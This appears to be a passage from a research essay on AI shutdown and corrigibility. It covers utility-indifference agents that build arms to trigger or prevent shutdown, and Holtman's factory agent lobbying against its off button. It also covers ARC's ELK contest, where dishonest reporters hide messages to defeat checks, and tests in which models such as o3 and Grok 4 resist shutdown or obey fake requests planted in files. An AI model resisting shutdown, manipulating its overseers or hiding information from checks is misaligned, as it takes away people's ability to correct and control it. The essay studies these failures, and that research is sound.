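Suppose that U_N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the coin or build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. By Theorem 4, it compares these options by their expected utility under U_N given no press. If it only watches, heads and tails are still equally likely given no press, so the expectation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expectation is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which causes its own shutdown half the time. It would build the arm even if doing so used up 4 of the 10 it gets for heads,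 since 6 is still more than 5.

The agent gains from the arm even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. The correction for tails gives the agent what it expects to get when nobody presses the button, and with the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads.

The same reasoning can lead the agent to prevent a press. If someone else has built an arm that presses the button on heads, the button stays unpressed only on tails, and the agent's expectation is 0. Removing the arm raises the expectation to 5.

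An agent that behaves this way with a coin would also take a gamble with a tiny chance of success, provided it could arrange to be shut down whenever it lost. If it couldn't reach the button, it could commit to doing something destructive after a loss so that the programmers would press the button. And if it expected them to shut it down after very good news, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

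Theorem 4 is still true in all these cases. It covers manipulation that lowers the agent's utility under U_N given no press, but the arm raises that utility from 5 to 10. Items 2 and 3 forbid any incentive to prevent or cause a press, and the theorem rules out only one form of incentive, so anyone who had taken it as a proof of those items would have approved this agent.

How bad the result is also depends on the list. Thorstad replaces the button with a more general notion of a shutdown request, and forbids only attempts to prevent requests in circumstances the designer specifies. An arm that issues a shutdown request on tails does not violate his list, but removing one that issues a request on heads would, if the specified circumstances included the coin toss.

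Soares and colleagues thought this fault might be fixable with counterfactual reasoning. The agent acts as though arranging for a press after bad news could prevent the bad news. Critics of evidential decision theory, which rates actions by what they are evidence for, call this mistake "managing the news". With counterfactual reasoning, the correction for a press after tails would be what the agent would have got if nobody had pressed the button *and the coin had still landed tails*, which is 0. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so the agent has no reason to build it. Soares and colleagues left the details to later work.

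### Why successors were harder to fix

"Corrigibility" anticipated more trouble with item 4, because the agent's neglect of its successors follows from item 5. A true U_N maximiser would write the plain software to gain 0.01, however low the result scored on U_S. If item 5 means that the agent must act exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button, the agent must write the plain software too, which item 4 forbids.

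On that strict reading, the conflict arises for any U, not just for utility indifference, whenever U_N even slightly favours a successor that ignores the button. But "otherwise" could also mean that the agent maximises U_N except where the other items require something else. The agent may then give up 0.01 for obedient software, but the list doesn't limit how much it may give up, so there is no definite claim about items 4 and 5 to prove.

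This tension falls short of a proof that nothing can meet the list. Soares and colleagues showed that their own proposals fail, and thought it possible that every simple combination of the same form would. (Thornley and Nayebi later proved general impossibility theorems, which need assumptions of their own.)

### Holtman's agent

Holtman kept utility maximisation and changed the model. His agent acts over many time steps and receives a reward at each one. Its reward function is also part of the simulated world, so the agent or something else might alter it. In the 2015 model, nothing can alter this function, and Holtman thinks this is partly why the agent there doesn't preserve its shutdown behaviour.

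His running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. It gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. The public slowly turns against petrol cars, and at the end of the sixth step people press a button, after which each petrol car earns −2. In any step the agent can build 9 cars instead of 10 and use the spare capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later. With no correction, it lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to do so. The lobbying stopped when the reward for each electric car after the press was set to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for delay and at 2.5 for an earlier press, the same pattern as with the fixed reward *c*.

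Holtman therefore adds a correction at the moment of the press. It equals the value of continuing from there under the old reward function, minus the value of continuing under the new one. The 2015 correction uses what the agent could expect before the observation, given no press. Holtman's starts from the world as it is when somebody presses the button, so it doesn't make up for a bet the agent has already lost. It also avoids a gap in the 2015 formula, which is undefined if the agent is certain of a press, because "no press" then has zero probability.

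He simulated a version of the coin example. The agent could gamble to double its output for one step, but if it lost, it built nothing that step and an arm pressed the button. With a correction based on the 2015 paper, the agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. With Holtman's correction, it refused whenever the chance was below 50%. Above 50%, it gambled and ignored what the arm would do, which he counts as a failure of item 3.

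He concludes that the agent, with some further measures, meets the five desiderata of 2015 and a sixth. The sixth requires the agent to maintain the equipment it will need for shutting down, which an indifferent agent would otherwise let decay. The support for this conclusion varies a good deal from item to item:

| Item | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | A proof that the agent then acts exactly like one with only the shutdown reward |
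| 2 and 3. Do not prevent or cause a press | An argument that designers can make tampering with the button costly |
| 4. Build only successors that obey | A proof that the agent protects its own shutdown reward; simulations of one kind of subagent; an assumption about other kinds |
| 5. Otherwise maximise U_N | A proof, with an exception for a penalty term |
| 6. Maintain what shutdown needs | The penalty term, and a simulation |

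For items 2 and 3, Holtman gave the agent one chance to press the button or disable it. When doing so lowered that step's production by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When it didn't change production, the agent was indifferent, and when it raised production by 1%, the agent did so. These items therefore hold only if interfering with the button always leaves the agent worse off on balance. One way to ensure this is to have a remote centre keep sending the agent signed permission to continue, and to treat silence as a press. The agent would then have to break the encryption or attack the centre to keep itself running.

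Item 4 depends partly on the penalty term, which subtracts 10,000 from the agent's reward at any step before the button is pressed where an agent with the shutdown reward could no longer score at least 5. In the simulations, this was enough to make the agent build a second petrol-car line that it could stop instead of one that it couldn't. It would not be enough for a line that builds only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman assumes that advanced agents will generally want subagents they can stop and redirect, since their plans may change. That prediction seems plausible for many subagents, but Holtman does not show that it holds for this agent.

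The proofs also have conditions. The main proof requires that the agent always have a best action that leaves its reward function intact. Holtman gives an example where this condition fails, in which a magical cat offers the agent petrol cars in exchange for deleting its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, deletes the term, and resumes lobbying.

Another condition is that the rest of the world must behave the same way whichever reward function the agent has. Holtman added it because he couldn't finish the proof without it, then wondered whether an agent might deliberately break it, and found that one would. The correction subtracts what an agent with the shutdown reward could achieve, so the agent can increase the correction it receives by making such an agent do badly. It builds a device that detects the shutdown reward function and sabotages electric-car production.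 Because the agent's actual reward function is different, the device goes off only in the calculation, where it lowers the amount subtracted. Holtman then designed a second version of the correction that doesn't need the condition. The attempt at a proof was useful because getting stuck showed him where to look for a failure.

### The dispute over the proof

The most specific objection to Holtman's result came up in the discussion under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. One of the post's authors argued that the agent would build successors that resist shutdown, because before the button is pressed it acts as though the old reward function will apply forever, and so has no reason to make its successors stoppable. A defender of the paper pointed to the simulations, in which an agent with the penalty term chose stoppable subagents and one without it was indifferent. The defender offered to code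 any case the critic expected to turn out differently.

In the critic's case, the agent makes a single decision, whether to build a machine that makes one petrol car per step forever or one that does so until someone presses the button and then makes electric cars. The critic was confident that the agent without the penalty term would choose the machine that ignores the button, but less confident about the agent with the term.

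Holtman's formulas are simple enough here to work out by hand. Suppose the press comes after six steps, and each step counts for 10% less than the one before, as in his simulations. Without the penalty term, the agent values the machine that ignores the button at 2 per step forever, for a total of 20. The obedient machine yields 2 per step for six steps, then switches to electric cars, which yield only 1 per step under the old reward function. The correction gives the agent the value of those later steps at the press, bringing the total to about 14.7. So the agent builds the machine that ignores the button, as the critic said.

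The simulations had a different result because their stoppable subagent waits for a stop signal from the main agent and doesn't respond to the button. When the main agent calculates its correction, it assumes it would carry on under the old reward function and never send the signal, so it expects the stoppable line to be as productive as the unstoppable one. Both sides were right about their own case, but item 4, "obey shutdown commands", covers both kinds of subagent.

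The penalty term reverses the agent's choice. Under the shutdown reward, the machine that ignores the button is worth −20, and the obedient one about −4 when the press is six steps away. A threshold of −10 would penalise only the machine that ignores the button. With the threshold of 5 from the simulations, the penalty applies to both machines until shortly before the press, and from then on only to the one that ignores the button. The agent still builds the obedient machine, but its penalties now end sooner if the press comes sooner. If it could influence when the button is pressed, it would have a reason to make that happen earlier, contrary to item 3.

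Another reader had already argued that the penalty term gives the agent a reason to press the button, mistakenly believing that the correction leaves the term out. Holtman replied that such an incentive would have shown up in the simulations and made the proof fail. The proof is weaker evidence than he suggests. It shows that before a press the agent acts like a maximiser of the old reward function plus the penalty term, so if an early press earns more under that combined function, the agent will prefer to press early. Holtman's argument for items 2 and 3 assumes that the normal reward function contains no incentive concerning the button, but in the two-machine example the penalty term can introduce one.

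The rest of the argument was about what the list is for. When Yudkowsky first came across the paper, he said he would be very surprised if it did what its abstract claimed. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the paper uses "corrigible" for a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. He thought the interesting thing about corrigibility was a way of thinking in which an agent has no motive to control people and knows that its own goals may be wrong. He also asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from its off switch could tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it.

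Holtman answered that any press should stop the agent, whatever caused it, because he wouldn't trust a learned system to tell people from rocks in an emergency. He considered an occasional needless stop acceptable. He had taken the desiderata from the 2015 paper, stated them as mathematics and proved what he could under stated conditions. He had worked in safety engineering, where people combine imperfect layers of protection and don't expect to eliminate risk. He treats the list as a specification, and each item as a safety property worth having even if the agent lacks some deeper disposition.

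The critics see the items more as signs of a single disposition, so they think a design that meets the items one at a time misses the point. The critic who posed the two-machine case also complained that the paper adds a patch for each new failure, and expected such a design to fail under conditions nobody had considered.

The 2015 paper partly supports each side. Soares and colleagues presented the list as a minimum and the button as a simplified model, which favours the critics. But they rejected their own proposals for failing particular items, and it would be odd to hold later proposals to a standard that nobody has written down. Holtman repairs the fault with the coin, provided building the arm takes some resources. His claim to meet all six items is too strong, since only items 1 and 5 have full proofs and the two-machine example casts doubt on items 3 and 4. He also reports that an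 agent in his later work provably meets all six and may still lobby, for reasons the list doesn't cover.

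## Checking a proposal by counterexample: eliciting latent knowledge

ARC checks proposals for eliciting latent knowledge with a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other looks for a case where it fails. The game takes the place of proofs, which are hard to give because the most important of ARC's conditions depends on the undefined word "knows".

### The builder and the breaker

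Christiano and colleagues call the two sides the builder and the breaker. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a way the world could be in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope training will produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
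5. The builder can object. They may ask for more detail and look for a contradiction in the test case, or argue that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another test case; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy. ARC hoped to find either a strategy that works on paper and is ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and casts doubt on whether ELK is possible.

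A test case only has to specify how the predictor works and how people answer the training questions, because no other details affect the result. In ARC's usual test case, both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if the second depends on the first, and each variable has probabilities given the variables that point to it. Someone who observes a few of the variables can use the net to work out how likely the possible values of the others are. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the people's, while the human simulator reasons with the people's net from the actions and the video alone.

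Real predictors are surely messier than this. Christiano and colleagues think the simplification is fair because a predictor could work this way, and a worst-case strategy has to cover every possible predictor. They add that it would be strange for a method to succeed on messy models and fail on a tidy one. That is true of a fully general method, but a method that relies on some regularity of real neural networks might work on those networks and fail on the tidy model.

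The builder and breaker can argue informally. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole category of strategies, such as every strategy that trains only on answers people are sure of, and the builder fills in details only if that fails. A claim can be vague as long as the player making it could make it precise on request, much as mathematicians leave out the routine steps of a proof.

### What counts as a counterexample

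To win a round, the breaker has to show three things about the model's bad answer:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should concern something concrete that people easily grasp, and the case should be a typical one. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is a typical theft. Replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is a borderline case, so the breaker can't use it.
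- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

If a model predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will leave a convincing fake, but still answers that the diamond is in the room, it fails on all three counts.

Two more cases in the report show when a model's answer counts as a counterexample. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. If the model's answer is that he picked 7 by chance, the breaker has no counterexample, because people have no better explanation of why someone picks 7. In the second, Alice asks for the capital of France. A machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts, and it makes him say "Paris". If the model's answer is that Bob remembered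 this from school, the breaker has a counterexample. People ordinarily explain recall this way, and in this case the explanation is unambiguously wrong.

ARC considers only clear cases, partly because every known proposal already fails on them, so arguing about borderline cases would not change any verdict. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that clear cases are enough for safety, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong at an earlier point, when an honest answer would have been clear. The restriction does leave out subtle manipulation, which they treat as a separate problem. For example, machines could change the course of Bob's life by nudging thousands of his "random" choices, without the model ever giving an unambiguously wrong answer.

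"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" focuses on the worst case because of a fear that a strategy that works for human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, before anyone can replace it.

### From easy questions to AI assistants

The first strategy in the 2021 report, training on easy scenes, fails because the human simulator does equally well on them. The next strategy gets labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then writes down what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that copies the observer's conclusion now gets the answer wrong in training, while the direct translator gets it right.

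The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons with human concepts, but more thoroughly, and checks for all hundred weaknesses. It makes mistakes only when the operator's trick has also fooled the predictor. The direct translator makes the same mistakes, so the two score equally well in training. Later the AI may find an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The thorough reporter misses the attack because nothing in the human model of the world corresponds to it.

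So the builder tries to improve human understanding. AI assistants run experiments, explain what they find and teach the operator, who can then devise and label tricks that were previously beyond any human. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that people can train such assistants safely and that the assistants report honestly. The breaker objects that gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less compute than any process that leaves people understanding the result. The report gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does may well take far more compute than training one that only predicts the shape. If the compute for assistants runs out before people have learned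 everything the predictor has learned, training can produce a reporter that relies on the best human understanding reached by then. That reporter misses any tampering that depends on knowledge people still lack.

This counterexample depends entirely on the requirement that a solution use few extra resources. With unlimited resources, the assistants could keep teaching until no gap remained. A reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked whether ARC therefore considered the unlimited version solved. ARC replied that the strategy would probably still fail, but that the counterexamples become stranger and less tidy. For instance, people might never work out all the science, however long they had. ARC did not expect a very slow solution to be much easier to find than a fast one.

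Another reply in that discussion explains why making the predictor worse matters more than making the reporter more expensive to train. If the reporter costs about 10% as much to train as the predictor, doubling its cost adds only another 10% of the predictor's cost, which developers might accept. But forcing the predictor to use human concepts could make its predictions much worse. In practice, then, the cost requirement means that a proposal must leave the predictor unchanged.

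The breaker's claim about science and gradient descent is only a plausible guess. Christiano and colleagues accept that a builder could refute it by showing that groups of people can learn whatever gradient descent can learn, with similar resources. But the breaker can consistently answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could discover a fact by a particular method, so the burden of proof falls on the builder.

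The last strategy in this chain searches directly for the change to the human picture of the world that would most improve people's predictions. It fails if the best picture doesn't include the concepts "diamond" or "robber", because then nobody can use it to label anything. ARC calls such a gap between two sets of basic concepts an ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues found no dataset that separates the two reporters, so they turned to penalties on a reporter's internal workings.

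### The nine features

In a contest that closed in February 2022, ARC asked outsiders to continue from there. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine features of a possible world, most of which come from counterexamples to earlier ideas. Unlike the five shutdown desiderata, these features describe the conditions under which a strategy must work, and it must work when all nine hold at once.

| What may be true of the world | Idea it defeats |
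|---|---|
| Translating the predictor's concepts into human ones is extremely complicated, and the human picture of the world is far simpler than the predictor's (features 1 and 2) | Penalise complicated reporters |
| Translation takes an enormous amount of computation, while working out what people would believe takes little (3 and 4) | Penalise slow reporters |
| A model can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true (5) | Penalise reporters that use the late stages of the predictor's computation |
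| The predictor is huge but has a very short description (6) | Penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors |
| The predictor foresees some tampering that looks normal to people (7) | Rely on people to notice tampering |
| After some tampering, nothing anyone does will reveal it (8) | Run more experiments afterwards |
| Hidden tampering need not resemble detectable tampering in any way people understand (9) | Learn from the detectable kind |

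The features about size and speed depend on the predictor growing while the human stays the same. Suppose describing how a person reasons takes 1,000 pages, and translating the predictor's variables takes one page for every ten. With 5,000 variables, the direct translator needs 500 pages, so a penalty on length favours it over the human simulator. With 50,000 variables, it needs 5,000 pages, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

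The easiest example of feature 5 is a cautious thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and will take the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft may or may not happen. The penalty on late stages is meant to catch the human simulator, which needs the finished video, but here it encourages a reporter to answer "yes, it's there" as soon as the camera is rigged.

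Feature 6 counters a cleverer proposal, in which the builder could penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. An honest translation depends on the details of one particular predictor. For instance, it might use the rule that the diamond is in the room if variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would be nonsense for a predictor with different wiring. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video, so it works with many predictors and would be penalised. But a bad reporter can avoid the penalty by including a description of its own predictor, quickly checking whether it is attached to that predictor, and answering in gibberish if it isn't. If the description is short, this adds almost nothing to the reporter.

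The last three features concern tampering. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* traces a group of earlier ideas to two hopes: that some further sensor or experiment would expose a tampered camera, and that covert tampering resembles visible tampering. Features 8 and 9 rule out both. If someone has disconnected the cameras and actuators from the world and replaced them with a convincing simulation, any further experiment takes place inside the simulation.

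Entrants could challenge the list by arguing that some of the features are impossible or inconsistent with each other. Without this rule, ARC could have made the contest unwinnable by adding assumptions. An entrant who found a contradiction among the nine features would also have made progress on ELK without designing a better reporter, because any counterexample that relied on the contradictory features would be invalid.

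Features 2 and 6 look contradictory, since the predictor has to be far larger than the human picture and yet have a shorter description. Christiano and colleagues reconcile them with a predictor that simulates physics, in which a few simple laws govern a vast number of atoms. But such a predictor also has to encode which arrangements of atoms are likely, including all its information about human psychology, and that is unlikely to fit in a short description. They doubt that this difficulty saves the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, but say the question isn't completely settled.

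The other place is feature 4. Working out what a person would believe is sometimes hard, because the world contains things like encrypted messages. ARC claimed only that people questioning the reporter couldn't think of questions that force it to do hard reasoning. It left open that the designer of a strategy might find a trick for generating such questions.

ARC also warned entrants that the breaker's favourite move is to suppose that you "get what you train for", and so to imagine a model that deliberately maximises whatever score the strategy uses in training. Entrants had to explain either why training wouldn't produce such a model or why the strategy would work even if it did. ARC suspected that better data alone could never be enough, which is in line with the impossibility theorem that Friedl and colleagues published in 2026.

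### The results

ARC offered a $5,000 prize for a strategy that handled every counterexample so far, even if it did not solve ELK. To break such a strategy, the breaker would need to assume something new about the world. ARC offered up to $50,000 for a promising strategy that it hadn't considered or that took a new idea to break.

ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and no entry won the top award. The first round covered 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000.

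The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and some contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC admitted underestimating how much the proposals would converge. When it announced the contest, ARC described a large space of strategies and said it had explored only a small fraction of them. The convergence is some evidence that the space is smaller than ARC described, although all the entrants had read the same report, which may have led them to similar approaches.

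The human simulator, unlike the direct translator, has to give the same answer in any two worlds with identical videos. So one could reward a reporter for answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

The breaker replies with a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose the video would leave a person 90% sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter says "no" in 10% of such cases, chosen by the random numbers. Its answers differ between worlds with the same video, but it is no more likely to say "no" when the diamond is gone than when it is safe. When people are confident, as they are in the training scenes, it agrees with them. This reporter takes little computation whenever the human simulator does, so the existing features already covered it, and the best entries of this kind got only honorable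 mentions.

The largest group of prizewinners had a better version of the idea. They rewarded the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, because random answers shouldn't help much. A dishonest reporter can still help by hiding messages in its choice of words. ARC thought a reporter could essentially always do this, so entries that this trick could break got honorable mentions. Some entrants also limited the reporter to a few possible answers and required those answers to be consistent. To defeat these proposals, the breaker had to suppose that the reporter could hide messages in facts that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC counted this as a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded these entries prizes.

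A continuity proposal would penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. In the first attempt the screen takes one second to go up, in the next half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can see it go up. The ninth and tenth attempts differ by about two thousandths of a second, and the direct translator describes them in almost the same way. The human simulator says that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts but safe in the tenth. Sam Marks, who had received the largest award in the first round, was the only winner in this family of proposals.

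The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is the difference between the predictor's internal states, but a predictor might store what it knows as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but completely changes what it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would change abruptly too. Asking for a smoother representation doesn't fix this, because the world itself can change abruptly. A tiny change in a ball's speed can decide which side of a ridge it ends up on. None of the nine features covered how smoothly the predictor represents the world, so the breaker needed a new assumption, and the strategy earned a prize.

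ARC wrote that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls, had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no doubt made mistakes it wouldn't have time to correct. It warned that missing out on a prize is not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. One hard call involved some entrants' proposals to penalise reporters that draw on too many parts of the predictor. The counterexample had the same structure as the one behind feature 5 but was technically different, and the rules didn't say whether that made it new. This mattered less because most of those entries had other ingredients that required a more complicated counterexample.

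### The argument over the worst case

Christiano and colleagues defend the worst-case standard partly as a research method. They can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to try one on a real model. If a solution exists, a demanding standard also narrows the search for it. If the search fails, people can still learn from it which weaknesses to watch for in the methods they do use. Christiano and colleagues also argued in 2021 that models were too weak for experiments to reveal the problem, but this argument is much less convincing now that models have improved.

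The obvious objection is that a strategy can be useful by making disaster less likely, even if it doesn't work in every conceivable world. The game treats a strategy that fails only in a far-fetched world the same as one that fails every day. It also gives no credit for combining two imperfect strategies that fail for different reasons, which is how safety engineers such as Holtman would normally proceed. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* concedes that a pathological example may interest only theorists, but maintains that even exotic counterexamples are extremely valuable in a search for worst-case solutions.

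A reader of ARC's results post thought the standard ruled out the most promising directions. Many different internal models can fit the same data equally well, so interpreting a model requires assuming something about how it is built, and a method that must work for all models can't rely on any such assumption. The rule about impossible features only partly answers this objection. It lets a builder rely on an assumption if no model could violate it, but useful assumptions about neural networks are more likely to hold nearly all the time than without exception.

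Mark Xu, a co-author of the 2021 report, answered another question there by putting the chance of a worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. He didn't expect ARC to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that seemed to show a fundamental reason the original couldn't be solved.

The standard seems well suited to finding faults but not to choosing among strategies that all have them. ARC in effect used a softer version to judge the contest, in which a proposal did better the more the breaker had to assume to defeat it. Someone choosing between imperfect proposals could use the same measure, along with an estimate of how likely each assumption is to be true.

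### What ARC turned to next

ARC later looked for ways to explain a model's behaviour. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera in scenes without tampering, then checking whether that reason still applies to a new scene. If it doesn't, something odd has happened, even if nobody can say what. The plan fails if no efficient method can tell some pairs of causes apart. ARC suggests quick tests for prime numbers as a possible example, since a number can pass because it is prime or because it is a composite number that the test wrongly accepts.

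In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes as outperforming random sampling. To find out how often a model does something, researchers usually run it on many inputs and count. If the model behaves catastrophically once in a billion inputs, a million runs will almost certainly miss it. ARC wants to estimate such rates from the model's weights instead, and has also listed desiderata for the estimators it would use. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network without running it, and does so more accurately than sampling when the network is wide. The method applies to networks with random weights, before any training. Hilton compares this to the base case of a proof by induction and expects trained networks to be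 much harder.

This result concerns accuracy averaged over random networks, a much weaker standard than the one ARC set for ELK. But the worst case matters again for trained models. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, notes that most cryptographers think it possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a model's weights could hide its workings in this way, nobody could explain the finished model by studying its weights. The breaker used the same idea in 2022 against entrants who hoped to recognise a human simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behaviour. ARC now plans to watch a model throughout training and record each new structure as it forms. It has mostly paused work on anomaly detection because nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture.

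Other groups have moved towards research that gives results sooner. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes giving up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems with empirical feedback. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

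Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, now uses probability estimates to argue for its ambitious research. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and a roughly 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. The plan requires that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that explanations are not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves, which he thinks is less likely than not. If the plan won't work, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

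## Testing trained models against an item

A trained language model doesn't come with a utility function to prove theorems about, so researchers test whether it shuts down when asked. They give it a task, ask it to stop, and count how often it stops. The scores depend a good deal on what the researchers count as asking and what they count as stopping.

### The maths problems

Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three models that resisted in 88% to 95% of runs were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4.

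In those runs, the models were told to solve the problems and warned that a shutdown was coming, but they were not told to allow it. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown almost ended the resistance in o3 and GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs, even when the instruction clearly told it to allow the shutdown if this interrupted its task. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction was given priority over "literally any other instruction".

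*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also notes that most models in the same experiment resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because the system prompt, where developers can put standing instructions, normally takes precedence over what a user writes.

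Thorstad cites a reply by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who ran a similar task on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if its very next step was the command that triggered the shutdown. When instructed in advance to comply, the model did so in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its progress. When the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown came before everything else, and that the model should keep issuing the command, it complied every time, even when the message added that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions removed the resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

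Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. They seem right about the motive, but the shutdown desiderata don't depend on it. The warehouse agent doesn't cut the wire out of fear either. A model that interferes with a shutdown to finish its maths problems violates the second item, which requires that an agent have no reason to interfere.

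The objection is stronger against the claim that anyone had *asked*. If the instructions don't make clear whether the task or the shutdown comes first, the test partly measures how a model reads an unclear request. The objection applies to the 88% to 95% figures, because those models had no instruction to allow the shutdown. Grok 4's 67% is harder to explain this way, because by then the instructions addressed the conflict directly. Operators will also word some requests badly, so a model that complies only with perfect wording is not very reassuring.

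Rajamanoharan and Nanda also noticed that Gemini sometimes issued no command because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. Their strict measure counted these attempts to obey as failures.

### ShutdownMod

*ShutdownMod*, which Thornley co-wrote, tries to remove doubt about who is requesting the shutdown. It takes a recording of an agent at work, including the agent's instructions, its commands and their results, cuts the recording off at some point, and adds a shutdown request. The model under test receives the edited recording as its own history. It can postpone, refuse, agree to stop, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the work all count as non-compliance.

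The experiment tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 are benchmarks of software tasks, and SWE-chat is a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. With six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, there were 63,000 tests. The non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

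Doubt about the sender explains only some of these failures, since 61% of those on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models put the task first. When Kimi K3 was told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop immediately, it replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. But in 18.5% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone. As with Gemini's silence, this looks more like a mistake about how to comply than resistance.

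Before adding the signature check, Thornley and his co-authors had tried the same requests as plain text. They also planted fake requests in files and query results that the agent read while working, where the right response was to carry on. The Terminal-Bench results show how much the check matters:

| Model | Did not stop for a genuine request, check available | Did not stop for a genuine request, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
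|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In the 2015 model, the agent observes with certainty whether someone pressed the button. A language model has to infer from text who wrote it. Without the check, Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine request and most of the fakes, while Fable 5 ignored almost all the fakes and 23% of the genuine requests. Some of that 23% may therefore be reasonable caution. Holtman was content for any press to stop his agent, even one caused by a falling rock. If an agent that reads other people's files followed the same policy, anyone who can edit one of those files could switch it off.

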